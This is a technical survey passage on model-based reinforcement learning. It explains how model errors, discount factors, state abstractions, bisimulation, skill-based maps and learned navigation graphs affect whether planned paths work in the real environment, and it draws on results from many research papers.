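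A planner can use a different discount factor from the one that defines the task. A lower one shortens the effective planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. People usually shorten the horizon to save computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that a shorter horizon can also lead to better behaviour in the real environment.

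They assume that the agent estimates its model from n samples of every action in every state. Their limit on the value loss is the sum of two terms. With rewards of at most 1, the term for short-sightedness is

1/(1 − γ_task) − 1/(1 − γ_plan)

which falls to zero as the planner's discount factor rises to the task's. The term for model error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ_plan)² and shrinks with more data, roughly as 1/√n. Lowering the planner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor 1/(1 − γ_plan)² from 10,000 to 100. The best compromise usually lies somewhere in between, and it moves towards longer horizons as the data grows.

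Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. If there are no ties, a planner that looks only at the next reward has the same best policy whatever the transition model. As its discount factor rises, more policies become best under some transition model. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best once the discount factor is high enough. A planner with more policies to choose from can more easily pick one that looks good only because of chance errors in the data.

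They tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent estimated its model from between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions, then planned perfectly inside that model. As the planner's discount factor rose, the value loss first fell and then rose. The best discount factor averaged well below 0.99 at every data size, and in almost every environment it rose with more data. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests policies on data held back from the model, performed almost as well as the best fixed discount factor at each data size.

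These environments probably favour short horizons. Every action leads at random to one of five possible states out of ten, so after a few steps it hardly matters what the agent did at the start. In the two rooms, by contrast, a robot that looks only five steps ahead never finds the door. The theory also covers only chance errors from having too few samples, not systematic ones, such as those from a model that ignores friction. But Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a harder task, in which a simulated rover collects rocks. Its planner had an accurate simulator but a limited number of sampled rollouts. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

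### Which errors matter

The simulation lemma takes the worst error over all states, although a policy may never visit the state where that error occurs. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a more exact version. For a deterministic model and environment with known rewards, it becomes

V̂ − V = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [V̂(predicted next state) − V̂(real next state)]

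The average covers the states and actions the policy encounters in the real environment, with earlier steps counting for more. A prediction error therefore affects the valuation only if the policy goes where the error occurs and the predicted next state has a different value from the real one. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The lemma measures error in probability, while most world models train on squared distance, which helps explain why learned models often do worse than the theory suggests. Like the total variation distance, ε ignores how far apart states are, so a deterministic model whose prediction is a millimetre off has the maximum ε of 2. Jiang argues that this mismatch may be why learned models have a poor reputation for compounding error. If training kept the error in probability small, the valuation error as a share of the maximum value would grow only in proportion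 to the horizon, which is about the best that methods that learn from single steps can do.

Squared distance is a sound measure of error when nearby states have nearly equal values. This holds across most of the floor in the two rooms, but not at the wall. A robot touching the near side of the wall, directly opposite the goal, still has 4.5 metres to drive, or nine steps. On the far side, it has 1.5 metres left, or three steps. If the wall is thin, a model that puts the robot on the wrong side is off by a few centimetres in position and six steps in value.

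Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states under the model, while the planner tries to maximize reward, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other. The team trained 1,000 models of the cartpole task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, then compared each model's likelihood score with the reward its planner earned. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when scored on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when the team used data from the whole range of states.

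The mismatch also appeared while a single model was training. On cartpole, with training data from across the state space, the reward peaked and then dropped while the prediction error on held-out data was still slowly falling. Stopping training at the lowest prediction error would have produced a worse controller than stopping at the reward peak.

In a more extreme test, Lambert and colleagues searched for changes to a cartpole model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood score rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the original and altered models produced similar plans except around one moment, where a small change in the model greatly altered the outcome. A test of average prediction error can therefore miss a fault that nearly halves the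 reward, though this experiment doesn't show how common such faults are, because ordinary training wouldn't search for them.

One proposed remedy gives more weight in training to states near a good trajectory, which must be known in advance. This helped when data was scarce, but training too close to the trajectory made things worse because the model learned too little about what happens when the cart strays from it.

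Other evidence is more mixed. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work in which performance improved less and less as models got better. It also cites a theoretical argument for one-step training, that in Bayesian reinforcement learning, single transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and choose a policy. But a network with limited capacity may still lose information the planner needs.

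### Predicting only what planning needs

If only some errors matter, a model could ignore the rest. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but estimates the value of every policy correctly. A model trained to predict everything may use much of its capacity on the static.

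Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Planning methods repeatedly apply the *Bellman operator*, which takes a guess v at the value of each state and updates it by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)] when the agent follows policy π

A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for chosen sets of policies and functions v, if both always give the same update. Planning with those policies and functions then works equally well with either one.

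Requiring a model to give the right updates for more policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models. In an environment with 10 states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Requiring the right updates for two suitably different policies and three functions leaves at most 140 degrees of freedom. With ten independent functions, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

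The designer has to choose the policies and functions before the agent has found a good policy. A model that gives the right updates for the policies in the training set may therefore give wrong ones for a new policy that the planner finds.

Grimm and colleagues see MuZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, as an example of their principle. Its model doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Jiang analyses a simplified form of its training loss, in which the model starts from a recorded state and runs through the recorded actions, and the rewards it predicts are compared with those the agent received. The predicted states can be anything, as long as the predicted rewards are correct.

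Jiang's counterexamples show two ways this can fail, one of which requires chance. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors at random. In one corridor, turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The robot can see which corridor it is in, so it can always get 1. When the true model replays the recorded turns, it picks a corridor at random, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 1/2. A false model with a single corridor that gives 0.5 for either turn has an average squared error of only 1/4. Training therefore favors the false model, which values the robot's best policy at 0.5 instead of 1. A planner using it would choose a certain reward of 0.7 over entering the corridors.

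The other failure can occur even in a deterministic environment. In the true environment, the reward is 1 if the last action is "left" and 0 if it is "right", regardless of earlier actions. The false model makes the same predictions, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right at every step. Random actions over 20 steps produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the recordings almost certainly don't include it, and the false model has the same loss as a correct one. A planner using the false model finds the sequence and receives 0 instead of the predicted 100. Training that also compared predicted states with recorded ones would quickly expose the error, because the false model distinguishes between histories that lead to the same real state.

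Neither example contradicts MuZero's results. Go, chess and shogi involve no chance, and MuZero learns from its own play, so it would try the sequence with a predicted reward of 100 and find that the actual reward is zero. The second failure is a greater threat to an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Jiang also points to a class of noisy linear systems for which other researchers have justified this kind of loss.

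When a model predicts latent states instead of rewards and the outcome involves chance, a high prediction loss may mean either that the model is bad or that the environment is unpredictable. The encoder can also lower the loss by dropping whatever is hard to predict, including information that matters for the task. This is a partial version of the collapse in which the encoder gives every image the same latent vector.

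### Training against the worst policy

Dann and colleagues take the planner into account when training the model. Their goal is the model whose largest valuation error over all policies is as small as possible:

minimise over models: the maximum over policies π of |V(π) − V̂(π)|

Keeping the model's largest valuation error across policies small would limit any planner's value loss, by the factor-of-two argument. That maximum is hard to compute, but an easier bound can replace it. If values change smoothly with the state, the largest valuation error is provably at most a constant times the total one-step error that a policy can accumulate in the real environment. Finding the worst policy then becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the model's error. The agent trains a policy to reach states where the model is wrong, collects data there, and trains the model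 on it.

The first experiments tested prediction in five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples of difficult events such as ground contact and joints reaching their limits. The new method reduced the error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For a pendulum, the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so anyone choosing a model by average error would have chosen the standard one. The comparison was uneven, however, because the standard model never received the extra data used by the new method.

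In a second, fairer test, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, a physics simulator, and then had to train a new policy using only the learned model. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained with the standard method, which collected data by seeking reward, failed in three. The methods differed in both how they gathered data and how they trained the model, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed.

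The practical method loses part of the original idea because its one-step error doesn't depend on reward. Television static therefore adds to the error again unless the model reproduces the static's distribution. The method also requires running policies in the real environment to find the model's weaknesses, which may be slow or dangerous for a physical robot.

### Visual quality and task success

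It's easy to judge how good a large video model's output looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that generate better-looking video help an agent more. Its tests are *closed-loop*, meaning that the agent replans as it goes. Each time it replans, the agent compares a few plans by the views that the world model generates for them.

In the recognition task, the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object. In the navigation task, it has to reach the place shown in a photograph. The table gives success rates in percent, before and after additional training on recordings that pair actions with observations.

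| World model | Recognition, before | Recognition, after | Navigation, before | Navigation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | – | 35.4 | – |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| Wan2.2 (larger version) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 43.1 | 46.5 |

Before the extra training, Wan2.1 produced attractive videos but responded only to text descriptions of the actions, and in navigation it helped less than the much smaller SVD. Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher visual quality scores did not reliably do better in the recognition task. Success did rise with what they call controllability, the similarity between the predicted view after an action and the real one. Because controllability is a measure of prediction accuracy, the result counts against judging a model by how good its videos look, but not against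 judging it by how accurately it predicts the effects of actions.

Some of the differences are small. Wan2.1's improvement in navigation was ten more successes in 144 episodes, and a smaller version of Wan2.2 hardly improved. The best recognition score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes text prompts and had no extra training. Recognition also tests more than planning, because the agent uses the generated views as further evidence about the object.

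In robot manipulation, the benefit of a world model depended on the policy proposing the actions. When a vision-language model proposed them, the robot succeeded 44.5% of the time without a world model and 46.5% with the best one, a difference of four episodes in 200. With a weaker proposal policy, a world model raised success from 24% to 44.7%. A world model may therefore help by rejecting bad proposals even when it predicts contact too poorly to improve on good ones.

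Newer systems show a similar gap between visual quality and usefulness. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited gains on robotics-specific measures. *ProWorld* (2026) directly tests how well a world model evaluates robot policies, by running the policies inside the model and comparing their predicted success rates with real ones. Across 12 policy-task pairs, the correlation was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

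ProWorld still overrates weak policies. Its fitted line gives a predicted success rate of about 10% for a policy that never succeeds in reality, down from 18% before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data. This bias does little harm when picking the best of several policies, since the predicted order is nearly right, but it matters more when deciding whether a policy is good enough to use.

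## Why the best path on an abstraction may not be the best real path

The value losses so far came from errors in the model's numbers, such as a transition probability that is off by one percentage point. A plan can also fail when every number is exactly what unlimited data would give, if the model treats two situations as the same although an action has different results in them.

### Averaging over merged states

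The simplest kind of abstraction is *state aggregation*. A function φ assigns each detailed state s to one abstract state φ(s), or *cell*. Theory papers call the detailed states *ground states*. A planner that works on cells needs a reward and a set of transition probabilities for each cell, but the states inside a cell may have different ones. The usual solution, which Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) set out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, is a weighted average. Each detailed state g has a weight ω(g) between 0 and 1, and the weights within a cell add up to 1. For a cell C and an action a,

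R(C, a) = Σ ω(g) · R(g, a)

T(C′ | C, a) = Σ ω(g) · P(next state is in C′ | g, a)

where both sums run over the detailed states g in C.

This definition does not fix the weights. If the model is learned from recordings, each state's weight is roughly its share of the recorded visits to its cell. The same environment, divided into the same cells, can therefore produce many different abstract models.

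### A wall inside a cell

A small version of the two rooms has six squares, and the robot moves one square per step. The wall runs west to east through the middle row, with a door in the eastern square.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North row | Goal | Floor |
| Middle row | C (the wall cuts it in half) | Door |
| South row | Start | Floor |

The southern half of the cut square is c₁, and the northern half is c₂. A step north from c₂ reaches the goal, but a step north from c₁ hits the wall and leaves the robot where it was. The abstraction merges both halves into the cell C. Suppose the recordings contain equally many visits to each half, so each has a weight of one half.

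In the abstract model, going north from C reaches the goal with a probability of one half. That takes two tries on average, so the route through C takes an average of 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The detour through the door takes four steps: east, north, north and west. The planner therefore chooses the route through C. But a robot coming from the start always lands in c₁, so it keeps driving into the wall and never reaches the goal.

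Half of the recorded attempts to go north from C reached the goal, so the model's estimate of one half is correct, and more recordings would only confirm it. Replanning doesn't help either, because after each bump the robot observes that it is still in C and the model gives it the same odds as before.

No weighting gives the right plan for both halves of C. If c₂ has weight w, the route through C takes 1 + 1/w steps on average, so it is shorter than the detour whenever w is above one third. With a weight of zero, the planner correctly sends the robot from the start to the door. But it also sends a robot in c₂ to the door, a trip of three steps, even though the goal is one step away.

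### What happened before the robot entered

The abstract model treats every attempt to go north from C as a new coin toss. In the real environment, how the robot entered C has already determined the result. The outcome depends on the past as well as the current cell and action, so the process is no longer Markov.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a deterministic example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b, and the abstraction merges 2a with 2b. Taking action a from the merged state always leads to state 3 if the previous action was a, and never does if it was b. The reward is also 0 in one case and 1 in the other. No single set of probabilities and rewards for the merged state can describe both cases.

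Losing the Markov property does not always harm the plan. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes an agent that must reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. If the abstraction merges all the squares in one row, no Markov model can predict which column the agent will be in when it leaves that row. But the agent only has to keep going forward, so the plan is still right. Abel calls such a model wrong but potentially useful. In the wall example, by contrast, the lost detail determines whether the chosen action works.

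Abel reports a 2006 result by Li and colleagues that merging states with the same best action can lead to a bad plan. For example, suppose one one-way tunnel leads to a reward of 1 and another leads to nothing. Driving on is the only possible action in either tunnel, so both have the same best action. If the abstraction merges them with equal weights, the merged tunnel has a value of one half. A robot choosing between the worthless tunnel and a certain reward of 0.4 will then choose the tunnel. Li and colleagues showed that merging is safe if the best action also has the same value in both states.

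### States that are nearly alike

Few pairs of situations have exactly equal values, so Abel and colleagues worked out how much a planner can lose when merged states are only similar. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If merged states differ in Q* by at most ε for every action, the value loss is at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof goes through three steps.

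1. Averaging within a cell changes the value of an action by at most ε. The same can happen at every later step, discounted by γ, so the abstract model's values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the real ones.
2. As with policies, the planner can lose up to twice this amount, or 2ε/(1 − γ), by picking the wrong action.
3. It can make such a choice at every step, which divides the loss by 1 − γ once more.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit depends heavily on the discount factor.

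| Discount γ | Difference ε | Maximum value | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 2 |

At γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.01 gives a limit of twice the maximum value, which guarantees nothing. To bring the limit back down to 2, merged states must differ by no more than a millionth of the maximum value.

In the wall example, a small loss repeated at every step becomes a total one. Suppose the goal gives a single reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. From c₁ the robot can reach the goal in three steps, for a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81. If it first bumps into the wall once, it arrives a step later and the return falls by 0.081 to 0.729. But the planner chooses the bump at every step, so the discounted losses add up to 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81, the full return available from c₁.

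It's also hard to check whether states have similar Q* values, because that requires the solution to the planning problem. Abel and colleagues therefore analyse a second condition that uses only rewards and transitions. Merged states must have rewards within ε of each other and, for every cell, probabilities of moving there that are within ε. The limit on the loss is then

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

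where |S| is the number of detailed states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,800 when the maximum value is 10. The limit is so large partly because ε applies to each destination separately, and many small differences can add up. To guarantee anything in this case, ε has to be below about 0.00006.

These limits describe worst cases. In experiments by Abel and colleagues, approximate merging made a variety of tasks smaller with a limited loss of value. But the limits are little help in deciding how coarse an abstraction can be for a long task.

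### Merging only states that behave alike

With ε = 0, the condition on rewards and transitions becomes *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each cell. Because this definition depends on the cells it defines, an algorithm finds them by repeated splitting. It first groups states with the same rewards. It then splits any cell whose members have different chances of reaching some other cell, and continues until no cell needs splitting. In the wall example, the first grouping separates c₁ and c₂ because going north earns the reward in only one of them.

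When all the states in each cell behave alike, the weights don't matter, because the average of equal numbers is the same under any weighting. The process on cells is then Markov, and the best plan on the cells is also the best real plan. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) says this idea builds on a condition from 1960 called *lumpability*. Kemeny and Snell used it to describe when a Markov chain remains Markov after some of its states merge.

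Exact bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. If the robot's wheels slip slightly more in one spot than in another, the two spots may need separate cells. The grouping also depends on the reward. If every reward is zero, all states can share one cell, because every action always keeps the robot in that cell. Such a model can't help the robot reach any new goal.

### Abstractions for a given set of skills

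Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, look for an abstraction that works for many goals. Their planner has a fixed set of skills, each with a set of states where it can start, a policy and a rule for when to stop. They call φ *dynamics-preserving* if, for every skill o and every state s that the agent can reach,

P(s′ | s, o) = P(s′ | φ(s), o)

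P(o can start | s) = P(o can start | φ(s))

φ(s) then predicts where a skill will end, and whether it can start, as accurately as s itself does. This condition is stricter than bisimulation because φ(s) must predict the detailed next state, not only the next cell. Unlike bisimulation, it places no requirement on reward, so the same abstraction can work for different goals.

Whether c₁ and c₂ can share a cell now depends on the skills. They can't if one of the skills is "go one square north", but they can if the only skill available there is "go to the middle of the doorway", which ends in the same place from either half. With only that skill, a robot in c₂ will go round by the door, although the goal is one step away. This plan is the best these skills allow, but a better skill could shorten it.

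A *grounding function* turns each abstract state back into a probability distribution over detailed states, so that simulated trajectories can be compared with real ones. By the paper's main theorem, the two have exactly the same probabilities if and only if φ is dynamics-preserving. The wall example shows why the condition is necessary. The merged model predicts the right share of successes over both halves of C, but it also gives a positive probability to trajectories that go from c₁ straight to the goal, which never happens. The theorem compares whole trajectories, so errors for c₁ and c₂ can't cancel out.

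For the other direction, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris build a model that satisfies the theorem. Its abstract state contains the previous value of φ, the current value, and the skill that led from the first to the second. This extra memory is necessary because the same value of φ can stand for different mixtures of detailed states, depending on how the agent got there.

A map with a finite number of places can therefore be exact only if each skill leads to the same distribution of end states wherever it starts, or if a designer can split the skill into a finite number of versions that each meet this condition. "Go to the middle of the doorway" meets it, but "go one metre north" does not, because each starting point leads to a different end point.

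### When the condition holds only approximately

A learned abstraction will satisfy the condition only approximately. Let δ be the largest transition error, measured as in the simulation lemma but for whole skills, and δ_R the largest error in a skill's reward. For any policy on the abstract states, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris show that the valuation error is at most

(δ_R + γ·V_max·δ)/(1 − γ)

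where V_max is the maximum value. This limit has the same form as the lemma's, and it can be just as weak. With exact rewards, δ = 0.02, γ = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100, the limit is 198.

However, their proof uses the single-step discount, γ, even when a skill lasts much longer. If every skill takes ten steps, the same argument works with 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, in place of γ, and the limit falls to about 19 because an error can enter only once every ten steps. In the wall example, δ is 1 for going north from c₁ because the model puts half of the probability in the wrong place, so no version of the limit gives a guarantee there.

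The limit also requires the error to be small in every state. In training, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris maximise the information that φ(s) and the skill give about the next state, which reduces the average error over the recordings. A large error in a rarely visited cell with a wall through it would hardly affect that average.

The method was tested in two simulated environments. In pinball, a ball rolls among obstacles, the agent sees the table from above, and each skill moves the ball a fixed distance. In the ant maze, 29 numbers describe the state of a four-legged robot, and each of its eight skills walks it a short distance in one compass direction. The learned abstraction kept the ball's position and the ant's position and body orientation, but dropped most of the information about the ant's joints. The ant is the better test because a still picture of a pinball table doesn't show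 the ball's speed in the first place.

In pinball, an agent that practised inside the abstract model did about as well as one that practised the same skills in the simulator. In the ant maze, it learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. The researchers supplied the skills in advance and did not compare their abstraction with one that violates the condition, so the results show that such models can work, but not how much of the success is due to preserving the dynamics.

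### Longer skills, coarser maps

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) extends bisimulation to skills. States in the same cell must have the same available skills and, for each skill, the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each cell. The best plan over the cells is then also the best real plan that uses only these skills.

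They also prove that if a planner joins its skills end to end into longer ones and from then on uses only those, every abstraction that was safe before is still safe, and a coarser one may be safe as well. In their example, a driver planning to turn left has to know which lane the car is in, while a driver whose skill is "drive to the grocery store" only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is.

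To test this, Huang and colleagues limited how much information the latent state could hold and trained models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps. With a generous limit, planning succeeded about equally often at every skill length. As they tightened the limit, success fell first for the shortest skills and last for the longest. In the ant maze, a model with 20-step skills used 56 bits, and one with 5-step skills used 121. The smaller latent state gave the ant's position more accurately, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.90 for the larger one, where 1 is perfect. It had dropped details such as joint speeds, which matter little by the end of a long skill.

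On six tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average. The best of the six methods without a world model reached 71%. On a task of moving a cube, the method succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 68% for the best alternative. A safe abstraction is not enough for good performance, since the planner also needs suitable skills and an accurate model of them. The proof that training produces a safe abstraction assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the global optimum.

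### Remembering the previous cell

If the result of an action depends on how the robot entered a cell, the abstract model can take the previous cell into account. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) do this in *Realizable Abstractions*. In the wall example, a robot that enters C from the start is always in c₁, so the chance of continuing to the goal is correctly zero. A robot that enters from the goal square is in c₂. A robot that enters from the door square could be in either half, so the previous cell doesn't always determine which half the robot is in.

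Cipollone and colleagues deal with the remaining cases by requiring every transition in the abstract model to be *realizable*, meaning that a skill exists that achieves it, within a set tolerance, from every state where the robot could enter the cell. In one of their grid worlds, a cell has two entrances, 11 and 21 steps from the next cell. With γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching the next cell are 0.57 and 0.34, respectively. An abstract model that gives 0.6 is within a tolerance of 0.09 for the nearer entrance but far outside it for the other.

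Realizability alone would allow a model that assigns no value to anything, so the guarantee also requires that the model never underestimate what a skill can achieve. If both conditions hold, the best abstract plan leads to nearly optimal real behaviour. The bound on the loss grows with the number of cells but doesn't depend on the number of detailed states, which can be infinite, and this is an advantage over Abel and colleagues' bound for similar transitions. The accompanying learning algorithm, RARL, finds the skills by trial and error and lowers abstract rewards that prove too high. It can't redraw the cells, so someone still has to choose a division that makes realizable transitions possible.

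### Learned encoders

In modern world models, the encoder learns the abstraction from data and can keep too much or too little information. Dreamer, for example, trains its latent state to reproduce the camera image, including irrelevant details such as television static. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) gives the decoder direct access to earlier observations, so the latent state can leave such details out. The training objective measures how far the encoder is from meeting the reward and transition conditions of bisimulation.

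*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar idea to DINO-WM. A second encoder, placed after the fixed image network, shrinks the features for each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. Its training loss pulls the distance between two latent states towards the discounted distance between their predicted next states. The paper tests the models in a simple maze, changing the background but not how anything moves. Under the most disruptive change, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 80% to 48%, while the new model stayed at 78%. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds helped less, and its success rate fell from 82% to 64%.

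The smaller latent state may lower the success rate in some settings. In block-pushing, with only 1,000 training samples, the new model succeeded 36% of the time on the original background, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. Across the changed backgrounds, it succeeded more often than DINO-WM, at about 33% against 25%. Each rate in these tests comes from 50 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance.

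Toso and colleagues leave the reward out of their loss, so they need an extra term, as LeWorldModel does, to keep the encoder from collapsing. Their similarity measure also averages over the actions in the recordings, whereas exact bisimulation compares states action by action. If the recorded robot rarely drove north from C, the two sides of the wall would look almost the same by this measure, even though a planner might choose that action.

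## Planned paths that cannot be followed

A map can distinguish every place and still contain routes that no robot can drive, because planning also depends on which places the map connects. A person drawing a map by hand can check each connection, but a robot that builds its own map from camera images has to rely on a neural network to predict which images show neighbouring places. One wrong prediction can add a route that passes through a wall.

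### Graphs built from experience

In *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018) gave an agent a five-minute recording of a walk through an unfamiliar maze in the video game Doom. The agent turned the recording into a graph whose nodes are moments in the walk. Two moments are linked if they are consecutive or if a network rates their images as close. Links between consecutive moments are fairly safe, because somebody has walked them. The network's links, which Savinov and colleagues call visual shortcuts, are guesses, but without them the graph would be one long line that repeats every detour in the recording.

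The network learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random. In training, two images were labelled close if they were at most 20 steps apart and distant if they were at least 100 steps apart. Corridors can look alike, so the method compares short runs of images instead of single ones. To reach a goal, the agent matches its current view and a picture of the goal to nodes in the graph, then finds the shortest route between them with Dijkstra's algorithm. It heads for the furthest node on the route that the network still rates as reachable. It reached its goals about three times as often as the best alternative at the time.

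Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, used reinforcement learning to estimate distances instead. Their agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The graph has a node for every stored observation and a one-way link from one node to another wherever the predicted distance is short enough. In simulated houses, the agent reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while other methods' success rates fell quickly with distance.

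Eysenbach and colleagues also pointed out the main danger, which is that the network may wrongly predict that two distant places are close. The graph then contains what they call a "wormhole", and the search will use it as a shortcut.

### How few false links it takes

Suppose a map has 10,000 pairs of places with no real link between them. A map of about 100 places can have this many if each direction counts as a separate pair. A network that correctly classifies 99.9% of these pairs still adds about ten false links.

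A shortest-path search selects for error, because it will use any of the ten false links that shortens the route. If the 100 places lie in a row along a corridor, about half of the false links lead forwards, and each of those skips part of the journey from one end to the other. If the errors are independent, the chance that the graph contains at least one false forward link is about 99%. The shortest route in the graph is then almost certainly impossible to follow, although nearly every individual judgement behind it was correct.

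Larger maps are worse. With 1,000 places there are nearly a million ordered pairs, and the same error rate produces about 1,000 false links.

One defence is to train several distance networks and combine their predictions, for example by taking the longest distance any of them predicts. If three networks each made independent errors on 0.1% of pairs, all three would be wrong about only one pair in a billion. But networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller. Eysenbach and colleagues found that combining networks raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away.

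Another defence is to keep the map small. In *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020) merge two observations into one node only if they are interchangeable both as starting points and as destinations. For example, two pictures of a table may look almost identical except that in one a bottle is tipping over the edge. The robot can get from the upright bottle to the falling one but not back, so the pictures need separate nodes.

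If the distances to and from merged observations differ by at most τ, merging lengthens a route of k links by at most 2kτ. With 20 links and a τ of half a step, that is up to 20 extra steps. This bound applies to the route's length in the graph and doesn't rule out a link through a wall, because the predicted distance there is badly wrong.

Emmons and colleagues therefore remove false links in two further ways. They keep only the links from each node to its nearest neighbours, so the number of possible errors grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square. They also let the agent practise on random goals. Whenever it fails to reach the next node on its route, it deletes the link to that node and plans again.

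They tested this in a maze with walls so thin that points on opposite sides had nearly the same coordinates. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues succeeded 28% of the time, even after 400,000 steps of practice and deletion. With the smaller graph and the same amount of practice, success rose to 100%. Both parts of the remedy matter. In another maze, the smaller graph succeeded 38% of the time before practice and 93% after it, while a randomly thinned graph reached only 65% with the same practice.

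In the harder Doom maze, success rose from 39% to 61% overall but was only 26% for the most distant goals. Emmons and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to places that look alike but are far apart. Practice also takes time, in this case 114,000 steps. *Lifelong Topological Visual Navigation* (2021) describes a later system that keeps pruning its graph while the robot carries out its actual tasks.

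### Links that work most of the time

A link that exists can still fail sometimes, because the robot slips or turns too early. If each link works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a route of five links succeeds 77% of the time, a route of ten 60%, and a route of twenty 36%. For the twenty-link route to succeed 90% of the time, each link must work about 99.5% of the time.

This can happen even if no prediction error grows, though the result resembles compounding error. The robot can observe its true position at every landmark and still have a 36% chance of finishing. That chance depends on whether the robot can recover from a failure. If a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, it can try again, and it needs about 21 attempts on average to cross all twenty links. If a failure ends the task, as when a robot drops a glass, the chance of success stays at 36%.

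Retrying a false link is useless, so the robot has to tell false links from sound ones that happened to fail. Suppose 1% of links are false and always fail, while sound links fail 5% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the link is false is only about 17%, but after two in a row it is 80%. A rule that deletes a link after a single failure, like the one Emmons and colleagues use, would remove many sound links. That does little harm if there are other routes, but it could cut off a room with only one door.

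### Skills that do not join up

Two skills can each work perfectly when tested separately and still fail in sequence, because the first may end where the second cannot start. Suppose the skill "go to the door" in the two rooms stops anywhere within 30 centimetres of the middle of the doorway, but the skill "drive through the door" works only from within 10 centimetres of the middle. If all stopping points are equally likely, the robot can continue only a third of the time. The plan fails in the other cases because the abstract state "at the door" includes positions from which the second skill doesn't work.

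Researchers in classical planning call the guarantee missing here the *downward refinement property*. An abstraction has this property if every abstract plan can be filled in with real actions. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) credits the term to Bacchus and Yang (1994) and contrasts the property with *ordered monotonicity*, which roughly means that every real solution can be derived from some abstract one. A map of the two rooms that shows both the door and a false gap in the wall can satisfy ordered monotonicity because it includes the real route, but it lacks downward refinement because it also includes the route through the gap.

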